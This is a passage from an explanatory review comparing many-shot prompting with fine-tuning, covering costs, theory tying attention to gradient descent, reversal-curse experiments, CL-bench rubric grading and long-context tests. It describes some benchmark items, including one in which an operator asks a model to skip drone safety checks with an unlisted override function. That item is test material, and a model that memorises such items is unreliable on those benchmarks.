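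Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from the examples. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with copies of the first one. This made little difference with 16 examples. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 67% to 65.8%, so the correct reasoning contributed something. But Qwen3-8B had scored 57.6% with 16 examples, so it kept more than four fifths of its improvement from the extra examples even though almost all the reasoning was wrong. Qwen3-14B kept about half. Much of the benefit must have come from the questions, the answers or the amount of relevant text, as it did when Gemini saw unsolved problems.

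They also propose a way to order the examples. An embedding model converts each worked example i into a list of numbers, e(i), which represents a point in space, with similar texts close together. The prompt then traces a path from point to point, and the change of direction at each example is the angle:

θ(i) = arccos( u(i) · u(i+1) / (|u(i)| |u(i+1)|) ), where u(i) = e(i) − e(i−1)

A small total angle means that the subject changes gradually, as in a good textbook. 128 examples have too many orders to check them all, so the program searches for a good path, much as route planners look for a short tour of many cities. With 64 geometry examples, this ordering raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128, the gain was only 0.2 points, and in number theory most gains were small and some scores fell.

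### Training a model to use its prompt

Ordinary training rarely includes documents with hundreds of solved examples followed by a new case, so small models get little practice with such prompts. In *You Only Fine-tune Once*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on prompts of this kind from about 30 datasets, filling each prompt with as many examples as would fit in 32,000 tokens. They then tested the model on datasets it had not been trained on.

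Training on such long prompts is wasteful if only the last answer counts. He and colleagues made every answer in the prompt a target. For a prompt with questions x(0) to x(n) and answers y(0) to y(n), the loss is the sum over all k of:

−log p( y(k) | x(0), y(0), …, x(k−1), y(k−1), x(k) )

The model predicts the first answer with no examples before it and the hundredth with 99, so a single pass trains it for both short and long prompts. The table shows the best accuracy on the test sets in per cent.

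| Task | Prompting, original model | Prompting, after this training | Fine-tuned on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic-150 | 90.8 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Banking-77 | 55.8 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| Inference between sentences | 78.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| Question answering | 80.1 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Prompting came within 1.4 points of separate fine-tuning in every row. The huge gain on Banking-77 probably overstates the method's benefit. Bertsch and colleagues got 86.8% on that set from a slightly earlier Mistral 7B without any such training, and their 90.6% on Clinic-150 almost matches the figure here. The original model's 55.8% on Banking-77 may therefore reflect a problem with the set-up, such as answers that were not valid labels. Even so, the gains on the other tasks are substantial for a model this small.

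He and colleagues estimate that the training takes about 70 hours, compared with one hour to fine-tune for a single task. It therefore saves time for an organisation with more than about 70 tasks, or for a company that trains a model once for all its customers.

The examples used in such training need to vary in how similar they are to the question. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with up to five examples per prompt, mostly on translation. Models trained with random examples learned to ignore even a very close match in the prompt, because they had seldom seen a useful example. When the training examples were always similar to the question, the models usually did worse on questions without close matches and became more prone to copying answers that did not apply. Mixing random and similar examples largely avoided both problems.

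### When fine-tuning pays for itself

If the two methods are about equally accurate, the choice comes down mostly to money. Let F be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, L the number of tokens of examples, and r the price of reading one cached token. Assuming that the new message and the answer cost the same either way, fine-tuning breaks even after N queries:

N = F / (L × r)

The table uses 100,000 tokens of examples and current cached prices. The values of F are assumptions. The $20 value is the cost of renting eight A100 chips at $2.50 each for one hour, the time He and colleagues consider typical. The $5,000 value allows for an engineer's time to prepare the data, train the model and test it.

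| Where the examples are cached | Price per million cached tokens | Examples, per query | Break-even if F = $20 | Break-even if F = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.001 | 20,000 queries | 5,000,000 queries |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $0.02 | 1,000 queries | 250,000 queries |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $0.04 | 500 queries | 125,000 queries |

The engineer's time matters far more than the computing. The timing of the queries also matters, because the cache expires after five minutes without use. On Fable 5.2, writing 100,000 tokens to the cache costs $1, so if every query arrives after the cache has expired, fine-tuning that costs $5,000 breaks even at 5,000 queries instead of 250,000. A bank with light traffic could avoid this by sending a trivial request just before the cache expires each time, for about $6 a day.

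Keeping one rented chip switched on for a fine-tuned model would cost the bank $60 a day, which would pay for reading the cached examples 3,000 times on Fable 5.2 or 60,000 times on Haiku 5.5. Below those daily volumes, fine-tuning never breaks even, however cheap the training was. Prompting is somewhat slower, since Agarwal and colleagues found that doubling an already long prompt nearly doubled the time per answer, even with caching. But each time the bank redraws its categories, it would have to pay much of F again to fine-tune, compared with $1 to write the new examples to the cache.

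## Whether learning from a prompt resembles training

Many-shot prompting and fine-tuning often reach similar accuracy, but the model may learn differently in each case. If learning from a prompt works like training, findings about one method should apply to the other, and the choice between them is mostly about money. Otherwise, the two methods will fail on different questions, and a bank would want to know which ones. Some researchers have worked out mathematically what a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all large language models) computes when it reads examples. Others have taught models the same new material both ways and compared what the models could do with it.

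### Fitting a line from examples

In the simplest case, the prompts contain only numbers. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer with 9.5 million weights on such prompts. Each prompt was based on a linear function, which multiplies each of the 20 numbers in an input by its own coefficient and adds the results. The prompt gave some inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. A program drew new coefficients for every prompt, so the model could only work them out from the examples.

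Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, makes no error with that many. The transformer's average squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where answering zero every time would score about 1. Memory can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million functions seen in training would have left an error of around 0.2. Bertsch and colleagues think their small models classify messages by finding similar examples, but the transformer was doing more than that, since averaging the outputs of the nearest examples gave far larger errors.

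The same approach worked for harder functions. On decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a transformer with 100 examples in its prompt outperformed standard tree-fitting programs.

### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which moves them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can carry out one such step on the examples in its prompt without changing its own weights.

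Take a function with a single unknown coefficient, y = w·x, and let the loss be half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x(i) − y(i))²

The slope of this loss is Σ (w·x(i) − y(i)) · x(i). Gradient descent with a step of size s therefore changes a starting guess w into:

w′ = w − s · Σ (w·x(i) − y(i)) · x(i)

Multiplying both sides by a new input q gives the prediction after the step:

w′·q = w·q − s · Σ (w·x(i) − y(i)) · (x(i)·q)

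The sum in the last line has the same form as attention. The key is x(i), the query is q, their product is the score, and the value is the error that the starting guess makes on that example. The construction needs two simplifications. A single token has to hold both x(i) and y(i), and the layer has to use linear attention, which uses the raw scores without converting them into proportions.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (2, 4), the starting guess is w = 0, the step size is 1/6 and the new input is 3.

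| Example | Key: x | Score: 3 × x | Value: 0 × x − y | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −3 | 2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −36, and multiplying by the step size of 1/6 gives −6. The layer adds this to the entry of the query token that holds its answer, which starts at 0, and a final change of sign turns −6 into 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result. The slope at w = 0 is −(2 + 2 + 8) = −12, so a step of 1/6 moves w to 2, and the answer is 2 × 3 = 6.

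One step is enough here only because the squares of the inputs add up to 6. If the prompt contained (2, 4) twice, the same step would overshoot to w = 3.33 and the answer would be 10. Ordinary attention would get the original example wrong, because it would convert the scores 3, −3 and 6 into proportions and return a weighted average of the three outputs, about 3.9.

To test whether training would find the weights they had written down by hand, von Oswald's team trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with 10 inputs and 10 examples. The trained weights closely matched the handwritten ones, apart from a difference in scale. On inputs larger than those in its training, the layer's error also grew in the same way as gradient descent's.

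Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant in which each layer also adjusts the inputs to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than others. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which makes a similar correction. Von Oswald and colleagues found a weaker resemblance to gradient descent with ordinary attention.

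### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

A later result needs far fewer assumptions. In each layer of a transformer, the output of attention goes into a small feedforward network, which starts by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the examples in the prompt, and a′ the output with them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing the examples makes no difference to the feedforward network's result if W changes by:

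ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Since aᵀa = |a|², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. ΔW is the smallest change to W that has this effect. It has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

For example, suppose W leaves its input unchanged, and the examples move a token's attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The formula then gives a ΔW that adds twice the first number to the second, so the new matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2). The examples may matter just as much for a token whose attention output without them is (0, 1), but this ΔW has no effect on that token, so each token needs its own ΔW.

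Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the prompt and to more realistic layers. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered the designs of current open models, including Gemma and Llama, which need a further adjustment besides the one to W. They asked a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt, recalculated the weights before each new token, and got the same forecast token for token. (In a low-precision number format, only 87.5% of the tokens matched until they switched to a numerically more stable formula.)

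This equivalence can't explain why trained models learn from their prompts, because the formula holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and for any weights, even the random ones of an untrained network that can't learn anything useful from its prompt. The computer also never actually changes W, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit. They rewrite the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way.

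Their experiment on linear functions is better evidence that the two kinds of learning are alike. They compared the implicit weight changes from a growing list of examples with the real weight changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. The error fell in a similar way with both methods, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. But the transformer was trained only on linear functions.

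Fine-tuning changes the weights once for all later messages, while a prompt acts like a new weight change for every token of every message. This difference is important for the bank. In a one-layer model, Dherin's team could approximate these per-token changes with a single fixed change, an idea related to methods that actually update the weights on the input.

### From toy transformers to language models

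Most of these experiments used models trained on the same kind of problem as the test, such as linear functions, and in the same format. A large language model instead acquires the ability to learn from prompts while training on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the earlier work shows only that some transformers can run gradient descent, which leaves open whether a model like LLaMA does.

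They also object to the weights that von Oswald and colleagues wrote by hand. In a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because only the product of the two matrices has to match the construction, and two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros.

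The step size is a more serious problem. It has to depend on the number of examples, and Shen and his co-authors point out that nobody has explained how a transformer would set it. In the worked example above, one extra pair made the answer wrong, and a language model has to handle 4 examples or 4,000 with the same weights.

Another objection is that a prompted model's answers depend on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on the whole set at once gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B with eight labelled news items in ten different orders. Its predictions varied much more across orders when the items were in the prompt than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on them, even with versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. This objection is strongest for short prompts, since Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters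 less for classification as the number of examples grows.

Finally, Shen's team compared prompting and fine-tuning directly, using the same one to eight examples for each. The ten tokens that the model ranked as most likely to come next overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on eight examples hardly works. The model classified 42% of the news items correctly, compared with 69% after fine-tuning on 512 examples, so the comparison was partly between a model that had learned the task and one that hadn't.

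Researchers who tested whether learning from a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent suggest that a prompted model recognises the task from the examples and then relies on what it already knows. That fits the finding of Agarwal and colleagues that a list of unsolved problems can help as much as worked solutions, but it does not explain well how a model learns Kalamang. The researchers themselves describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis and admit that the version they tested, which covers every pretrained model and every task, may be too strong.

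### Six artificial languages

Whatever happens inside the model, researchers can still test whether the two methods teach it the same things. In April 2026, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with six artificial languages and 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights. The languages combined two grammars with three alphabets, and their strings had no meaning. In one grammar, three kinds of short unit make up a longer phrase:

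- the first unit is 6 5 or 6 4 5
- the second is 9 8 7 or 8 7
- the third is 3 1 or 1 2 3

One permitted order is first, second, third. So 6 5 8 7 3 1 is a correct phrase, but 6 5 8 7 3 2 is not. Other rules combine these phrases into complete strings.

The models received up to 1,024 correct strings, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. They could not have seen these languages in training, and they were given no instructions, so there was no wording for models to interpret differently. Ghosh's team compared the two methods at their best settings, choosing how many passes to make over the fine-tuning data and how many times to repeat the strings in the prompt.

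Comparing the models by the probability they assign to new correct strings would not be fair. A prompted model reads the test string after a long list of others, while a fine-tuned model reads it alone and with different weights, and either difference can raise or lower the probabilities of all strings. Learning also makes incorrect strings more probable if they closely resemble correct ones, so a model's score can improve even if it has not learned the rules.

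Ghosh and colleagues instead test whether a model can tell correct strings from incorrect ones. They add, delete or replace one token in a correct string and use a parser to confirm that the result breaks the grammar. They then compute the model's loss on both kinds of string. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

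Suppose a prompted model has a loss of 2.0 on every correct string and 2.5 on every incorrect one, while a fine-tuned model has a loss of 1.0 on both. The fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability to correct strings, but it scores only 0.5 because its loss is the same on incorrect ones. The prompted model scores 1 because its loss is always lower on correct strings. Shifting all of a model's losses equally doesn't change its score, so scores can be compared across methods and models.

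With enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. Results from prompting varied much more between models. The comparison between model families used at most 32 strings because some models had small context windows. Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78 and Llama 2 models 0.77, but Llama 3 models averaged only 0.59, barely better than guessing. When Ghosh's team compared the two methods on models of about 7 billion weights, fine-tuning did better in most cases, and its lead usually grew with more strings. Prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

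They then tested the models on strings from related languages, made by changing one to five rules of the grammar. The two methods tied, doing well on the language with one changed rule and poorly on the others. The tie is weak evidence that either method generalises well, but the low scores are not necessarily a failure, because a model that has learned one grammar perfectly need not favour strings from another. The tie may also not hold for ordinary language. On an English dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar data, though the researchers suspect that some of the models had seen that dataset in training.

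The alphabet affected performance more than the grammar did, especially for prompting. Prompting did worst with tokens that rarely occur in ordinary training data, even though the rules were the same. Fine-tuning was more robust to changes in the alphabet.

The experiment also offers some evidence on whether fine-tuning and prompting produce similar learning. Strings with a high loss after fine-tuning tended to have a high loss after prompting too. This correlation was generally strongest with few examples, when neither method had produced much learning, and weakened as the number of examples grew.

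### Facts to reverse and combine

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed it. Language models often can't if they learned the fact by fine-tuning, a failure known as the reversal curse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning and prompting on this and similar problems, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The facts were invented so that the model could not already know the answers.

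The experiments used four sets of facts:

- **Celebrities:** 3,600 short descriptions of fictional people. For some people, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked for the name.
- **Comparisons:** 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between the correct reversal (glon are less dangerous than femp) and its opposite.
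- **Syllogisms:** 69 pairs of statements. From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", for example, it follows that all troff are yomp.
- **A connected world:** 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Some questions reversed a fact and others combined several.

In each test, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers.

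| Test | Fine-tuned on the facts | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on facts and added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | near zero | near perfect | near perfect |
| Comparisons, reversed | lowest | somewhat higher | highest |
| Syllogisms | above chance | much higher | highest |
| Connected world, reversed | above chance | higher | higher, often above prompting |
| Connected world, little-known categories | low | barely higher | still low |

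The celebrity result is the most striking because fine-tuning did worse than an untrained guess. Training had rewarded the model for producing certain names after a description, and it kept giving those names higher probability even when they were wrong. The loss function helps explain this, since fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director" makes the words after the name more probable but doesn't train the model to predict the name from those words. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match the description in the question to the same description in the sentence, then find the name next to it.

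Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the connected world, where other facts could help. If the documents state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can infer that eagles are birds in more than one way. But neither method did well on categories when the documents said only which larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else about them from what it knew of the larger category.

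Prompting did better in the connected world even though the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. They did this partly because many facts appeared more than once and partly because the model handled longer prompts poorly. Nonsense words seem to have hurt prompting too. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, prompting became much less accurate, which is consistent with the trouble Ghosh's models had with rare tokens.

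The remedy in the last column of the table uses prompting to improve the training data. A model reads each sentence and writes rephrasings and reversals of it. It also reads all the facts together and writes out what follows from combining each document with the others. The researchers add this text to the original facts and fine-tune on the result. The added text contains no new facts, but it states conclusions that were only implicit in the originals, so the model can learn to predict them. The extra computation happens once, before anyone asks a question, and the facts no longer need to be in the prompt.

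Splitting the added material into separate sentences made it more effective. If a document states a fact and then its reversal, the model can predict much of the reversal from the first sentence, so the loss on the reversal is small and changes the weights very little. When the reversal is a separate training example, the model has to learn it. Splitting the original documents, which mostly lacked such repetition, sometimes made the results worse.

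Lampinen and colleagues also tried an invented procedure similar to finding the derivative of a mathematical expression, where, for instance, "sin" becomes "meep". Prompting usually did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. As the number grew, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting stayed about the same.

### Which method suits which kind of question

Fine-tuning seems better at learning a pattern shared by many examples, when the new cases follow the same pattern. In the artificial languages, every string gave more evidence of the same few rules, and fine-tuning could go over the strings repeatedly. Prompting seems better when the model has to use a fact in a different form from the one it read, or combine it with other facts. A bank that only wants its messages sorted therefore loses little by fine-tuning. If it wants answers about its lending rules, where a question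 may start from the exception and ask for the rule, it should put the rules in the prompt or add such inferences to the training data before fine-tuning.

This division may not hold for the largest models. Ghosh and colleagues tested only models with at most 13 billion weights and without the usual training to follow instructions. They expect fine-tuning to keep its lead because it should also improve with size. That is not very convincing, since their fine-tuned models already scored above 0.99 and had almost no room to improve, while the prompted ones had plenty. In their tests, bigger models were not always better at learning from the prompt. But in tests by Lampinen and colleagues, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the syllogisms in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, so the advantage of prompting on such questions may depend on having a sufficiently capable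 model.

Lampinen's comparison covers only one family of models, from 2024, none of which reason at length before answering. Reasoning could reduce the weakness of fine-tuning, because if a model can recall a fact in the order it learned it, the model could write the fact down and then use it like any other text in its context window. Reasoning could also improve prompting by letting the model combine facts step by step. Outside researchers can't settle this on a model like GPT-6 Astra, because they can't fine-tune it.

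## Applying an unfamiliar rulebook, and using a million-token window

If a bank puts its lending rules in the prompt, the model has to work out which rules apply to a case and follow all of them, including those that the question doesn't mention. Sorting messages into categories tests very little of this. CL-bench, which Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, tests it with unfamiliar manuals, laws and data. Most of its inputs would fill about 1% of a million-token window, so it barely tests whether models can use the rest. Researchers test this with much longer inputs and, usually, much simpler questions.

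### Five hundred contexts and a drone manual

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data. The experts invented some of it, such as the complete law of a fictional country. They also altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, and drew on obscure or very recent sources. The altered material is an especially good test because the model has to follow the prompt where it contradicts what the model learned in training.

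Each context comes with up to 12 tasks, for a total of 1,899. About half of them build on earlier tasks in the same conversation. The experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, for each task. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved just 0.9% of them, so models can rarely do these tasks from what they already know.

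In one task, the context is the manual of a drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics, which lists the functions a program can call to navigate, handle cargo and comply with safety rules. The model must turn an operator's requests into pseudocode using only these functions. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative. The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the manual.

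Gemini 3 Pro identified this and refused. It then had to write a legal flight plan, but failed. Its plan left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, a call the manual requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria.

### Scores and kinds of error

The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, solved only 18.1%. The table shows the percentage solved by category, with the average input length in tokens.

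| Category | Example | Input length | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Judging a case under fictional law | 8,300 | 25.3 | 18 |
| Rule systems | Playing a game with new rules | 12,200 | 23.7 | 17 |
| Procedures | Troubleshooting from a product manual | 8,500 | 23.8 | 19 |
| Discovery and simulation | Finding a law in experimental data | 16,700 | 18.1 | 12 |

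In the last category, the model often has to infer a rule from data instead of reading it, and Dou and colleagues conclude that induction is harder for models than deduction. Results vary within the category, though. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its average for the whole benchmark, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the tasks set in simulated environments. This category also has the longest inputs of the four, so the difficulty of induction may not explain the whole gap.

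Results varied even within one field, depending on how a model had to use the rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying explicit legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did much worse when they had to weigh evidence and give legal advice, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 points lower. A bank could reasonably expect a similar gap between looking up the fee for a late payment and deciding whether an unusual borrower qualifies for a loan.

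Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused part of it in 61.5%, broke a formatting instruction in 35.3% and refused to answer in 1.4%. Weaker models ignored the context more often, in up to 66.3% of failures, but all ten models misused it at similar rates. More reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort.

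Scores have since risen slowly. In May, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 was the new leader with 27.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20.8%. On 1 December, a price index by AnotherWrapper (2026) ranked only three models, with Tencent's own Hy3 first at 23.8%. None of these scores is for a current frontier model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do much better.

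### How much of the failure is strict grading?

One of the tasks gives the position of an electron at a series of times as it spirals through a magnetic field, and asks for the angle at which it entered. GPT-5.2 calculated a speed of 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it, which gives:

θ = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) = 27.0°

This is correct, but the answer failed because GPT-5.2 did not explain why it took the field to point along the z-axis or state the units of the data columns. The first complaint is fair, since the instructions required a brief justification. But few people who wanted to know the angle would reject the answer over the missing units, especially since the working gave the speeds in metres per second. Under all-or-nothing grading, this omission counts as much as a drone flight without airspace clearance.

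In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026), GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks.

With so many criteria per task, a low score might seem inevitable. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.76, it would meet all of them in a task of average length about 1% of the time:

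0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01

GPT-5.1 did far better than that. Tasks with few criteria are easier to pass, which explains some of the difference, but its errors must also have been concentrated in certain answers. It missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks. If the benchmark had allowed one miss per task, GPT-5.1 would have solved about 37%. That is a large improvement, but it still missed two or more criteria in nearly two thirds of the tasks.

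*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark by the same institutions, covers everyday material such as group chats, notes and workout logs. Its strict scores are even lower, averaging 13.8% across ten models, with 19.3% for the best, GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria in about 77% of the tasks. In one task, it had to find the biggest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. It correctly picked convenience stores, but got the monthly totals wrong, misclassified cash withdrawals and added unsupported speculation. Such an answer might still help a customer, though a bank couldn't use it in a report.

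Most of the missed criteria are not arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues separated criteria about the facts in an answer from those about local rules, such as required formats, checks, ordering and exact wording. In one of their examples, a long document explains how to log events, and the user only tells the model to record any anomalies. If an event number is missing, the document requires the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words breaks the rule.

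Criteria of this sort made up 55.4% of all criteria and 75.3% of those missed in tasks that failed by a single criterion. Only 23.3% of them could be inferred from the user's question, but Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% to something in the context or the task and found no basis there for 0.4%.

Models could usually identify these rules when told to look for them. Zhong and colleagues had the model list the local rules, write an answer that followed them, then check the answer against the list and fix any violations. The list covered 94.4% of the relevant criteria, which the model never saw. This procedure raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and that of the small open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.14% to 19.42%. Lists from other tasks lowered the score below the starting point, and a general self-critique using the same amount of compute didn't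 help. None of twelve other methods, including several kinds of retrieval, gained more than one point.

Retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, so it understandably misses rules that the question doesn't hint at. It is harder to explain why GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks when given a list of nearly all the rules. Knowing the rules was evidently not enough for it to apply them all, and some failures involved facts or calculations instead.

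How the rules are presented can matter a great deal. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rules conveyed through diagrams, screenshots and videos, with the same strict grading. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best, meeting 76.6% of the criteria and solving 26.5% of the tasks. On a subset of tasks that could sensibly be put into words, its score rose from 37.5% to 75% when the researchers supplied the rules and the case as text. They also tidied the material when converting it, so the improvement came from clearer organisation as well as from not having to read images.

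CL-bench has no human baseline, so we don't know what share of the tasks a careful person would solve under the same grading. The experts who wrote the tasks already know the answers, and other people might lack the background. In a check of 100 graded answers, annotators agreed with GPT-5.1's verdicts more than 90% of the time. That is good for this kind of grading, but wrongly rejecting a single item fails the whole task. If the grader wrongly rejected 1% of correct items, it would fail about 15% of perfect answers to a task with an average number of items.

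A score of 24% is therefore closer to the share of answers that somebody could use without checking than to the share of documents the model understands. That standard is demanding, but right for a bank that wants to send out loan decisions automatically.

### Failures in short inputs

The average input in CL-bench is 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000, well within every model's window. Dou and colleagues found that most models' scores fell with length, from about 25–35% with contexts under 4,000 tokens to 5–10% above 32,000, though GPT-5.1 still solved 16.2% of the longest tasks. But even with the shortest contexts, which run to a few pages, models failed at least 65% of the time, and a larger window would not help with those tasks.

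Length may not be the only cause of the decline, since a longer manual usually contains more rules and allows harder tasks. *CL-bench Life* found no consistent decline when models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 got its best score, 23.1%, on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. Failures on the benchmark came mostly from misusing the context. GPT-5.4 did this in 79.7% of its failed answers and ignored part of the context in 36%. In group chats, models often misjudged who had authority over whom. One mistook the person who had set up a chat channel for the boss, when somebody else was making the final decisions.

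To measure the effect of length itself, researchers need to keep the question simple while the input grows.

### From one hidden sentence to a chain of facts

The earliest widely used test of this kind, called needle in a haystack, hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question about it. The sentence might state that the vault code in Leeds is 4471, and the question might be "What is the vault code in Leeds?" This is about as easy as a search can be for attention, because the question and the sentence share several distinctive words. The query of a token in the question matches the keys of tokens in the sentence, and little else in the text matches as well. Chroma, which makes a database for retrieval, points out that near-perfect scores on this test led people to assume that models handle long inputs equally well in other tasks.

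Later tests remove one or more of the things that make the search easy. nrehiew's blog post *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* describes how RULER, a 2024 set of tests, added several needles as well as distractors, which are sentences that resemble the right one. If the text contains the codes for Leeds, Hull and York, matching on "vault code" is no longer enough to find the right one.

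MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can pick out one of several almost identical items in a long conversation. For example, a user might request eight poems about tapirs, scattered among many other requests, and the model then has to reproduce the sixth poem. All eight match the description, so the model has to track their order and copy one without mixing in lines from the others.

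NoLiMa removes the wording that a question shares with the sentence that answers it. The text might mention that a customer lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which customer has been to Paris. The model has to connect the two using knowledge stored in its weights, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while thousands of other sentences compete for attention. Customers rarely use the same words as the bank's rulebook, so this is probably closer to real use than the original test.

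Multi-hop questions require a chain of searches. If one page gives the name of a borrower's guarantor, another names the guarantor's employer and a third gives the employer's credit rating, the model can't look for the rating until it has found the two names. Mistakes also accumulate, so a model that gets each link right 97% of the time completes a chain of five links correctly 86% of the time. Gonzales's *The Million-Token Lie* cites a proof that a transformer with two layers can't answer even two-hop questions. This limit matters little for large models, which have dozens of layers and can also write down each result before searching for the next.

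Chroma's report on what it calls context rot combined several of these changes. Chroma used needles that matched the question in meaning but not in wording, and varied the surrounding text. It also tested questions about long chat histories and a task in which the model had to copy a series of repeated words. Chroma kept the tasks easy so that only the length would change, and performance still got worse as the inputs grew. The copying task is weaker evidence than the others because a longer input also requires a longer output, which creates more chances for error.

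### The neglected middle

In 2023, researchers reported that models used information at the beginning and end of a long input much better than information in the middle. The usual experiment gave a model a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last. The finding became known as "lost in the middle", and many prompting guides still recommend putting important material at the beginning or end.

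*The million token models* repeated this warning as recently as spring 2026, when scores at a million tokens were still very uneven. On a version of MRCR, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at that length and Google's Gemini only 26.3%, although both had million-token windows. By September, Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on OpenAI's test with eight near-identical items at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. The items are spread through the conversation, so a model that largely overlooked the middle could not score nearly that high. The best models now mostly avoid this position effect, at least when the task is to find and copy a passage. Smaller models may still show it, and a bank that uses one can easily check by moving a rule around in its prompt.

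### Scores at a million tokens

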